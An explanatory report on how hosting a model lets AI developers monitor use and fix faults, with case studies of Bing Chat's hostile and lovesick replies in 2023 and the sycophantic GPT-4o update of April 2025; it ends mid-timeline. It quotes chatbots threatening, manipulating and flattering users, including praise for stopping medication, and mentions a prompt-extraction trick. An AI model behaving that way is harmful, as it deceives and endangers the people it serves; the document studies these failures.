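# AI deployment lessons that depended on the developer hosting the model

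## What a developer learns by hosting its own model

Iterative deployment means releasing AI models in steps, watching how people use each one, and applying the lessons to the next. Its advocates argue that real use exposes faults and abuses that testing before release misses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has based much of its public case for releasing new models on this idea. Microsoft has used it too, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on a narrower version when it asks customers to let it keep their conversations for a while.

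The best-known cases behind the claim come from hosted models, which run on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. Every request passes through those servers. A self-hosted model runs on the customer's own hardware, and its developer receives no usage data unless the customer chooses to send it. Some self-hosted models are also air-gapped, meaning they run on a network with no internet connection. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Releasing a model in any of these ways is also deployment, but the developer may hear very little afterwards.

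### The claim and what it justifies

OpenAI gives the general argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It used to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people across most kinds of work) to arrive in one jump. On that view, the main thing to learn from present systems is caution, so OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model at first. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, today's model is similar enough to tomorrow's that developers can learn something about the next model from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

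Someone who still expects a jump in capability can accept every report of a fault found after release, yet deny that any of them prepares us for the system that comes after the jump. OpenAI partly concedes this point when it describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing search engine in February 2023, and the chat feature became known for erratic conversations. Three months after the launch, Microsoft dropped the waiting list and opened the preview to anyone with an account. It said that real-world testing had been critical to its ability to expand, and that "innovating and learning in the open is part of a responsible approach".

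OpenAI has repeated the claim after its own failures. After an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, it wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that "our evals won't catch everything". *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's pre-release evaluations did not capture, and concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The model was in limited internal use at the time, so a developer can get at least some of the benefit without a public release, provided someone monitors the model.

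These statements are about deployment in general and do not address where the model runs. OpenAI is more explicit about servers in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which explains its contract for classified work with the Pentagon. The contract allows deployment only in the cloud, not on edge devices (hardware at the point of use). OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the department keeps within agreed limits, because OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers (automated filters that sort messages into categories such as harmless or suspicious). This argument supports keeping control of the machine rather than releasing early. On sharing model weights, OpenAI asks developers to consider how a malicious party might modify the model, but it does not discuss what the developer stops learning.

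### What a host can record and change

Telemetry is the data that a service records about its own use. For a hosted model, it includes the conversations, any scores that classifiers attach to them, and a good deal of information that contains no conversation. OpenAI calls this last kind system data in its data guide for API customers, and lists account information, profiles of end users, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. An account that begins sending requests around the clock, or several accounts that share one payment method, can stand out in these records before anyone reads a message.

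User feedback is what users deliberately tell the developer through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, reports or complaints. Public posts are a separate source, because anyone can read them and they would exist even if the developer received no telemetry.

The host also controls every copy of the model at once. It can run an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old, and compare how the two groups behave. OpenAI does this with a small number of users once a candidate model has passed its safety checks, and looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A host can close accounts, as OpenAI did with those of five state-affiliated groups that it described in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). A host can also change the product quickly. Microsoft altered the Bing preview weekly in response to feedback. In the April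 2025 rollback, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night and then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version.

Instruments of this kind measure only what someone has thought to measure. The A/B test results before that April update had favoured the update.

### From the consumer app to downloaded weights

Developers supply models in several ways, and most of them take something away from this list.

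A consumer app gives the developer the most data to learn from. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users can delete a chat at any time, and the company removes it from storage within 30 days. If the user allows training on it, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. It keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the data attached to a rating for five. Business customers can sometimes arrange for the provider to keep nothing, but The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that this option never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans.

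An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The developer still runs the model, but the customer builds what the end user sees. If the customer adds a thumbs-down button, the ratings normally go to the customer. What the developer can see also depends on its data retention terms. The table lists the current terms from OpenAI's guide and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

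| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses by default | OpenAI may keep them in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Anthropic does not keep them, except for "Covered Models" (30 days) |
| Longer retention | Where the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or third parties from harm | Where the law requires it; up to 2 years for flagged content |
| Zero retention | By approval; OpenAI may withdraw it for a given model and customer, with written notice | On request; Covered Models need Anthropic's express authorization |
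| What the provider may still keep under zero retention | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Flagged content, and data the law obliges it to hold |
| Training on customer content | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's express permission |

Anthropic's wording on API data retention varies. Its article *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API content within 30 days, which is a looser commitment than not keeping it by default.

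Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't store conversations, but it still runs the model, can change it, and can put each request through a classifier as it arrives. It cannot go back and review earlier conversations. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for such customers evaluate each interaction alone, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

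Anthropic gives the same reason for retaining data from its Covered Models, the ones it judges capable enough to need extra safeguards. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping one gets through, and the tasks in an espionage campaign may look unrelated until they are examined together. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, detecting either requires keeping prompts and outputs long enough to analyse them together. The 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9, 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

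Many regulated businesses found the rule hard to work under, and both companies have since moved towards a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer controls the cloud storage that holds the logs, Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of them, and the customer's staff receive the flags. Anthropic plans to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026 and offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models in the meantime. OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, also looks across related interactions. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees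 the full alert.

That may work well for known types of misuse. It is less clearly useful for discovering anything new, because a category has to be defined before a signal can be designed to detect it. Such a system would miss a change in the model's tone that nobody had defined as a risk.

When a cloud provider resells a model, the provider hosts it instead of the developer. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from several companies, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says it copies each company's software into accounts the company cannot enter. Developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and responses. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models, and all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days to run automated checks. OpenAI's open-weight models are exempt from this retention. For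 some models, customers can choose a mode in which, according to AWS, Amazon neither stores content nor shares it with the developer.

Some Claude models on another company's cloud work differently. Anthropic itself handles the data on Claude Platform on AWS and in Microsoft's Foundry service, so "Claude on Amazon" can mean either arrangement.

When a customer installs a closed model on its own premises, the developer may have no view of how it is used. Claude's deployment in the Pentagon's classified systems seems close to this case. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into the model once it is deployed there and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company also said that it cannot manipulate the model on those networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.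 Anthropic had a motive to stress how little it could do, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk and accused it of interfering in military uses of its technology. OpenAI was also supplying the Pentagon for classified work, but under a cloud-only contract, and it says it can update its classifiers there.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot see how the copies are used, and it loses control of them because it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. A cloud company may host the same model for its own customers, but the telemetry then belongs to that company.

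### What pooled traffic adds

How much does a developer gain from seeing many customers' conversations together? Take, as an illustration with invented numbers, a fault that strikes 1 conversation in 100,000 at random. A customer that has 10,000 conversations will meet it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. A host with 10 million conversations should expect it about 100 times.

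If those 10 million conversations were divided equally among 1,000 customers who didn't share their findings, about 905 customers would never see the fault, about 90 would see it once, and about 5 would see it more than once. Nearly everyone affected would see a single strange answer, which they could easily dismiss as chance. The difference is larger for a big consumer product. Microsoft counted more than half a billion Bing chats in 90 days, enough for the same fault to appear over 5,000 times.

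A fault can turn up in the host's pool of conversations without the host noticing it, though. Suppose the host has a classifier for the fault that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000. The 100 real cases would then be mixed in with about 10,000 false alarms. Without a classifier, the host finds the fault only if someone happens to look or enough users complain. Real faults also often depend on a particular kind of use, rather than striking at random as assumed here, so a customer whose work triggers one every morning may well notice it before the host does.

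A second illustration concerns faults that are common and slight. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2.0% of the answers they rate, and a new version pushes that up to 2.2%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not (5% significance). A standard rule of thumb for the number of ratings in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

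where p is the average rate, here 0.021, and d is the difference, 0.002. That gives roughly 82,000 ratings per group. (The fuller formula gives about 80,700.) These are ratings, and most people never rate anything. If 1 conversation in 100 gets a rating, each group needs more than 8 million conversations.

Even a single customer that collected 10,000 ratings and split them into two groups could reliably detect a rise from 2.0% only if the rate reached about 2.9%. But a jump from 2% to 10% would show up with fewer than 150 ratings per group, which a mid-sized company could gather by itself. Pooling ratings across customers is therefore most useful when a fault is rare or slight.

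### The same model on customers' hardware

We can test whether a lesson needed a hosted model by keeping the same model and users but running the model on the customers' own hardware, with no data returning to the developer. Customers can still read their own logs, and users can still complain in public.

The problem then has to be noticed, traced to the model and repaired, and success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Tracing it requires ruling out the user's instructions, the customer's software and the hardware, and repairing it means getting a correction to the copies in use. Users might notice a change in a chatbot's manner within hours and post about it, without any telemetry, while only the developer knows which change in training caused it. Or everyone may know the cause while old copies keep running for years because their operators see no reason to update. A single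 verdict on whether the problem "would have been caught" would hide these differences.

The answers also depend on what outsiders can access. With a downloadable model, anyone who has the hardware can examine the weights, rerun a suspicious prompt and compare versions, so an outsider may be able to trace a fault without the developer's help. Repairing the fault is harder, because each operator decides whether to install the developer's corrected version, and some will have modified the old one.

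When a closed model is installed at a single customer, only that customer's staff can test it. Secrecy rules may forbid them to discuss what they find, so the freedom to complain in public may be of little use. Repair could be easier because there is only one operator to persuade, though on an air-gapped network someone still has to carry the new version in.

The comparison holds the users fixed to isolate the effect of the host's position, but this favors self-hosting. A self-hosted release would often have fewer users and a different mix of them. Microsoft reported more than 100 million daily users for Bing as a whole, and very few of them would have installed a large model on their own machines.

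### Which cases reach the public

Nearly everything known about what developers find by hosting their own models comes from the developers themselves. Much of it appears in threat-intelligence reports, which describe malicious actors, their methods and the company's response. In 2024, OpenAI undertook to keep informing the public about state-affiliated misuse it detects "when warranted", which lets OpenAI decide which cases to disclose. A company can have good reasons to withhold a case, such as an ongoing investigation, but it also has commercial ones. A report about accounts found and closed is evidence that its monitoring works, and it has less to gain from describing a campaign that ran unnoticed for a year. It is harder for a company to stay silent about faults that users have already discussed in public.

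The published record includes only failures that someone detected. If a careful operator's requests look like ordinary programming help, the host has nothing to report. The published cases can therefore show that hosting sometimes lets a developer catch a problem, and occasionally how quickly, but they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how much went undetected.

Retention rules also bias the data a developer can study. Anthropic deletes most Covered Model traffic after 30 days but may keep flagged conversations for two years, so the conversations kept longest are those that existing classifiers could already flag. If a developer discovers an unfamiliar kind of fault three months after it began, the early conversations that would help trace it may be gone.

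When customers host a model themselves, the developer has no traffic to report on, so reports of incidents come from researchers, security firms, victims and the occasional customer willing to talk. A shorter list of incidents from such models could mean that they fail less often or attract less abuse, but it could also mean that fewer people were in a position to see the failures.

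## Bing Chat's erratic conversations, February 2023

Microsoft launched the new Bing as a limited preview on February 7, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could try a few queries but had to sign up for full access. The chat feature combined Bing's search index with a new language model from OpenAI. Within about a week, testers were publishing conversations in which the chatbot quarrelled with them, threatened them or declared its love. A few days later, Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

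### What testers published

The software developer Simon Willison collected several early examples in *Bing* (2023), a February 15 post on his blog. In one, a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet, gave the date as February 12, 2023, and then insisted that the year was 2022. When the user said their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus. It then called the user unreasonable and stubborn, and ended with an ultimatum and a button for admitting the mistake.

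Another Reddit user asked Bing Chat whether it could remember their previous session. It replied that it could, then displayed an empty box. When the user asked how that felt, it wrote that it was sad and scared, and soon asked why it had to be Bing Search.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions by claiming to be an OpenAI developer and posted about them on Twitter. He then asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name, found his posts and called him a potential threat. It wrote that its rules came first, that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

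Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, told The Ringer (2023) that he decided to test the chatbot himself after seeing screenshots like these. He spent two hours with it on the evening of February 14 and published the whole transcript two days later in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He first asked about its rules and abilities, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that people repress, and urged the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Three times it began to list or explain destructive acts, and each time a stock message replaced the text.

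About an hour into the conversation, the chatbot wrote that its name was really Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and that it loved Roose. It also told him that he was unhappily married. Roose tried to change the subject to films and then to programming languages, but the chatbot kept coming back to love. It gave him sensible advice on buying a rake, then went back to writing about love.

### Microsoft's explanation

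Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, the day after the conversation. Scott said he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that the length and range of the chat might have contributed. He added that Microsoft might experiment with limiting conversation lengths.

The next morning, Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) covered Microsoft's own account. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post subtitled "Learning from our first week", Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft added that getting such replies took a lot of prompting, so most people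 wouldn't see them.

Both reasons depend on how the system built each reply. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's description of its safety work, the model received the user's latest message together with the recent conversation, the hidden instructions and the top search results. Its own recent replies therefore became part of the input for the next one. A few intimate or hostile exchanges could make another more likely, and the effect could build as the conversation continued.

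The published transcripts allow a rough check, because anyone can count the user's messages before the chatbot's replies went wrong.

| Conversation | What the chatbot wrote | User message it was answering |
|---|---|---|
| Film times | The film was not out yet | 2nd |
| Film times | The user was wasting its time | 8th or later |
| Lost memory | It felt sad and scared | 4th |
| Von Hagen | He was a potential threat | 1st, apparently |
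| Roose | It wanted to be free of its rules | 16th |
| Roose | It loved him | 44th |

Microsoft's explanation fits Roose's conversation well. It fits the quarrel about the film less well, because the chatbot denied almost from the start that the film was out, although it became hostile only later. It doesn't explain the other two conversations. The reply to von Hagen opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked instructions reserved for the start of a conversation, so the threat was probably the chatbot's first response. The more likely triggers were the search, which gave the model his posts about the leak, and his question, which already presented its rules and his safety as being in conflict.

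Willison suspected a deeper cause. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. From the leaked instructions, he guessed that Microsoft might have skipped this step and relied on written rules, including one requiring the chatbot to be entertaining and engaging. If he was right, long sessions exposed a weakness the model already had. Microsoft's description of its safety work doesn't make clear whether it skipped this training.

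### What only the logs could show

Users' screenshots established what the chatbot was capable of writing. Microsoft's logs showed how people were using it.

In the first week, 71% of users' ratings of Bing's AI-powered answers were a thumbs-up. That is reassuring about search but provides little evidence about long conversations, because a user who had a long, disturbing conversation might account for only a handful of ratings among a great many for sports scores and recipes. The post that reported the 71% figure also reported the problem with tone. Approval ratings misled OpenAI more seriously two years later.

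The figures on session length were more useful. Microsoft announced the limits in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, where it wrote that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages and that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns, each turn being one question and one reply. Screenshots could not have provided either figure, because people post the strange conversations and leave out the dull ones.

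Microsoft's figures are weaker evidence than they appear. A log can show that a user stopped after four turns, but not whether the user found the answer or gave up. The 1% figure covers only very long conversations, while a five-turn limit interrupts every conversation that would have reached a sixth turn. Microsoft did not publish the share of conversations that would have gone that far, which would have been a better measure of the limit's effect on users.

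It also left out how often long conversations went wrong. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that there had been "literally a handful of examples" among the million testers Bing had by then (WHYY, *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, 2023). If each tester had held just one conversation, about 10,000 conversations, or 1%, would have reached 50 messages. Perhaps nearly all of them were harmless, or perhaps plenty of people had an odd experience and didn't tell anyone. Microsoft could have found out by scoring a sample of long sessions for tone, and it may have done so privately.

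Bing Chat's existing filters would not have been enough to answer the question. In Roose's conversation, they removed talk of viruses and hacking but let through an hour of declarations of love, which presumably matched none of the categories they were built to catch.

### The limits and what followed

About a week and a half into the preview, according to *Bing Unbound*, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. The limits came roughly five days after the film quarrel. After the fifth turn, the chatbot prompted the user to start a new topic, which cleared the model's input of the accumulated conversation that Microsoft blamed for the trouble.

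Microsoft also made the chatbot break off certain subjects. Mollman (2023) observed in *You are irrelevant and doomed* that when users asked the chatbot about its feelings or about Sydney, it now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. This mattered because the turn limit alone would not have prevented everything in the table. The exchange about lost memory, for example, fitted within five turns.

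Microsoft soon relaxed the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. A later update described a counter that showed users how many turns remained and a choice of three tones, from "Precise" to "Creative". Microsoft had also corrected some behaviours that made replies needlessly constrained or made them seem defensive or adversarial. It could therefore apply a blunt limit to all users at once, see how they responded, and begin loosening it within weeks. Fortune (2023) found that by mid-March people joining the waiting list hardly had to wait.

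The problem recurred after the repair. A year later, a Reddit user posted replies from Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, which had ignored a request to avoid emojis. Fortune (2024) quoted it as writing that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. The public again first saw the evidence in a user's post.

### Could Microsoft have found it before launch?

Microsoft had done a good deal of testing. The company says it began exploring GPT-4 in late summer 2022 and worked with OpenAI on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A separate group red-teamed the Bing product itself over several rounds, and other testers looked for weaknesses without acting as attackers.

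Microsoft also built an automated test. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a program used them to simulate a user talking to Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the resulting conversations, following guidelines that staff refined until its labels largely matched people's. Microsoft's description dates from April 2023 and covers improvements made during the preview, so it isn't clear how much of this was ready in February.

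Simulated users can hold long conversations, but only if testers think to have them do so. Microsoft measured harmful content, unsupported claims and attempts to get around the rules. It wrote that it learned only during the preview that very long sessions could push the chatbot out of its intended tone. Mehdi told NPR that the company hadn't expected people to talk to the chatbot for hours about personal matters.

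Scott told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI, wrote in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that the team had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months of lab work.

Scott's claim is too strong. Roose found the behaviour in one evening, with the same access as any other tester. Bing repeatedly insulted Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, and NPR's testers had strange experiences too. This suggests that the fault was rare across all conversations but fairly common in long, personal or argumentative ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of those went wrong. A tester who held 30 of them would have had about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of seeing the fault at least once, so Microsoft would not have needed a million users to find it.

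The preview revealed how people wanted to use the chatbot. Microsoft wrote that it hadn't fully envisioned people using chat for "social entertainment", a use that staff told to test a search engine are unlikely to reveal. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, acknowledged to NPR that a company which tried to anticipate every interaction might take so long that competitors would undercut it. He still thought it was irresponsible of Microsoft to release the chatbot at such a scale.

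### The complaints of November 2022

Some users had met this behaviour months earlier. On November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another passage from the same thread in which the chatbot declared itself "beyond your feedback".

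A second forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The company's baffled representative asked whether this was "regarding a Bing issue", according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023).

The chatbot probably did write something close to what the thread's contributors reported, although Mollman could not independently confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them when *Fortune* asked. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat feature, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. The thread also predates the February publicity, so its contributors can't have copied the style from the famous screenshots. It may have been a different model, though, since Microsoft described the earlier feature as based on "earlier models".

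Accounts conflict about what Microsoft knew. Mikhail Parakhin, then head of its advertising and web services, tweeted on February 19 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have missed a few complaints. Bloomberg (2023), however, reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix such responses. The company statement that Bloomberg quoted is vaguer, mentioning insights from earlier tests and continued tuning but not the complaints. Parakhin's correction therefore seems the better guide to whether anyone had acted on the forum posts.

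On that reading, a detailed complaint on Microsoft's own website didn't reach the people who could use it, even though Microsoft hosted the chatbot and could record its conversations. The user had named the chatbot, but the representative didn't know which product the post was about, so the complaint went no further. The turn limit came about 12 weeks after the complaint, when the chatbot had already launched.

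The complaints drew wide attention in February. More than a million people visited Willison's page of examples, by his count in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023), and Roose's story ran on the front page of the *New York Times*. NPR reported that the episodes put Microsoft's executives on high alert. They could respond within days because Microsoft hosted the model, but they had not looked into the complaints in November, when it hosted the model too.

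### If customers had run the chatbot themselves

If Microsoft had instead supplied the chatbot for customers to install and received no data back, the same people using it in the same way would still have noticed its odd behavior, because its insults and declarations appeared on their screens.

Reports of this behaviour might have been harder to believe if users had run the model themselves. Willison admitted that the film quarrel looked like a prank, but he accepted it because it resembled other examples, the poster had an ordinary Reddit history, and Ben Thompson, a technology writer he trusted, had described similar behaviour. All of that evidence was public, but every tester was also using one service run by Microsoft, so a sceptic with access could try it, much as Roose did. If a screenshot came from a private installation, the operator might have written strange instructions, altered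 the model or connected it to something unusual, and the developer would have no log to check.

If a user of an open-weight model shared the instructions, the settings and the full conversation, outsiders could rerun the conversation on identical model files. Bing's testers had a harder task because they were trying to reproduce behaviour in a product that Microsoft changed daily.

Outsiders could probably also have traced the problem to session length. Roose, who had no access to logs, noted that the Sydney persona emerged in extended conversations. A researcher with the weights could test the idea by asking the same question after 5, 15 and 30 turns. Comparing friendly and hostile users at each length would then separate Microsoft's two explanations, length and tone, which its published figures don't do.

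If operators had hosted the model themselves, the developer would not have known how many conversations a limit on turns would cut short. Each operator could have counted the turns in its own logs, but a company using the chatbot to search documents would have gotten very different results from a website offering companionship. The developer could not have combined these results, so it would have had to guess at a sensible default.

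A turn limit is easy to distribute because it belongs to the chat software around the model and doesn't require retraining or new weights. The software only has to count the exchanges and clear the conversation after the fifth. The developer could publish an update, or a competent operator could make the change independently. Many operators might choose not to, particularly if their users enjoyed long conversations. Later adjustments would spread even less evenly. Microsoft moved everyone from five turns to six by changing its own service, whereas an operator who had installed the five-turn limit would have to hear about the new one and decide to install it.

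The prospects are worse for a closed model at a single customer whose staff may not publish their conversations. An employee who has spent an evening discussing marriage with a work tool may not want to report it. If someone does, the report goes to the customer's help desk and perhaps to a contact at the developer, with no Reddit thread where others can recognise the same behaviour. The nearest precedent is Gupta's complaint to the puzzled representative, but Gupta could post it where strangers later found it. A support contract might give the customer a better-informed contact, but that person would have reports from only one customer.

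Such a customer could still fix its own copy. Its administrators could read the conversation, suspect that its length had caused the erratic replies, and set a turn limit the same afternoon. But unless they were free to tell the developer why they had set the limit, the developer would keep supplying the chatbot to other customers without one.

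## The GPT-4o sycophancy update, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI withdrew it early the next week. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Microsoft had not thought to measure the behaviour that went wrong in Bing Chat, whereas OpenAI had measured how much users liked its update and took their approval as a reason to launch. It had also trained the update partly on ratings of this kind.

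### What ChatGPT told its users

The most widely shared example came from a Reddit user who had asked ChatGPT about a business selling literal "shit on a stick". Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quoted the reply, in which ChatGPT called the idea genius and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". ChatGPT also complimented the user on having thought through production, safety and marketing. According to the Reddit post's title, it recommended investing $30,000 in the business.

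When a Reddit user announced that he was going to stop taking his medication, ChatGPT's reply included "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). VentureBeat (2025) described a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and received praise for clarity and self-trust. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to reassure someone who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats.

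The screenshots are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT misled people who asked sincerely, because several of these users were joking or playing a part. They are better evidence that the fault existed, since hardly any sensible adviser would back the Reddit user's business. That user also posted the prompt, so anyone with an account could try it while the update was live.

### How user ratings entered the training

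OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI explains that each update starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

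The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the weights determine the outcome when signals conflict.

For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes it had tested separately, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not explain what that signal measured or how much weight each reward signal had.

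An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the model writes two replies to a bad business plan. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while a signal that predicts users' ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

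flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. At a weight of 20%, the candid reply still scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If another change adds 0.1 to the flattering reply's total, the candid reply still scores higher without the ratings signal, by 0.8 to 0.7. A team that tested each change alone would therefore have approved both, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.76 to 0.72.

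OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Employees gave the *New York Times* a simpler explanation. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

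It isn't clear whether OpenAI had trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before the April update. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be doing so for the first time, after collecting the data for years. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, describes such ratings as an ordinary part of teaching its models. A *Wall Street Journal* article, excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the responses users preferred in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. According to the article, some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The April update probably added another measure of user approval to a model already trained on others.

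### The checks before launch

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm a malicious user might cause, so a model that encouraged a well-meaning user's bad idea could pass them. OpenAI reserves red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and an update to an existing model's personality would not obviously qualify.

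A small number of users then tried the remaining candidates in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In the last check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources remember a clearer warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

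These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since staff can discuss a problem in a chat channel without recording it as a formal test result. Either way, people who used the model for a while had doubts about the trait that later caused the trouble. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although the risk was well known. Its Model Spec included an instruction not to flatter users, the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

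A larger A/B test would not have helped. Larger samples make slight faults easier to detect, but here the ratings favoured sycophancy, so more of them would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. Microsoft's 71% approval figure for Bing had been uninformative about long conversations rather than misleading.

The A/B test was also narrow. Someone who gets a pleasant response about a business plan may rate the response highly, and won't learn for months whether the plan was any good. Participants had little reason to invent a terrible plan to see whether ChatGPT would object. Once the update reached everyone, many people did that and compared the results in public.

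### From rollout to rollback

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout finishes, and chief executive Sam Altman announces a model with better "intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | OpenAI monitors the update while complaints spread; late on Sunday it changes the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
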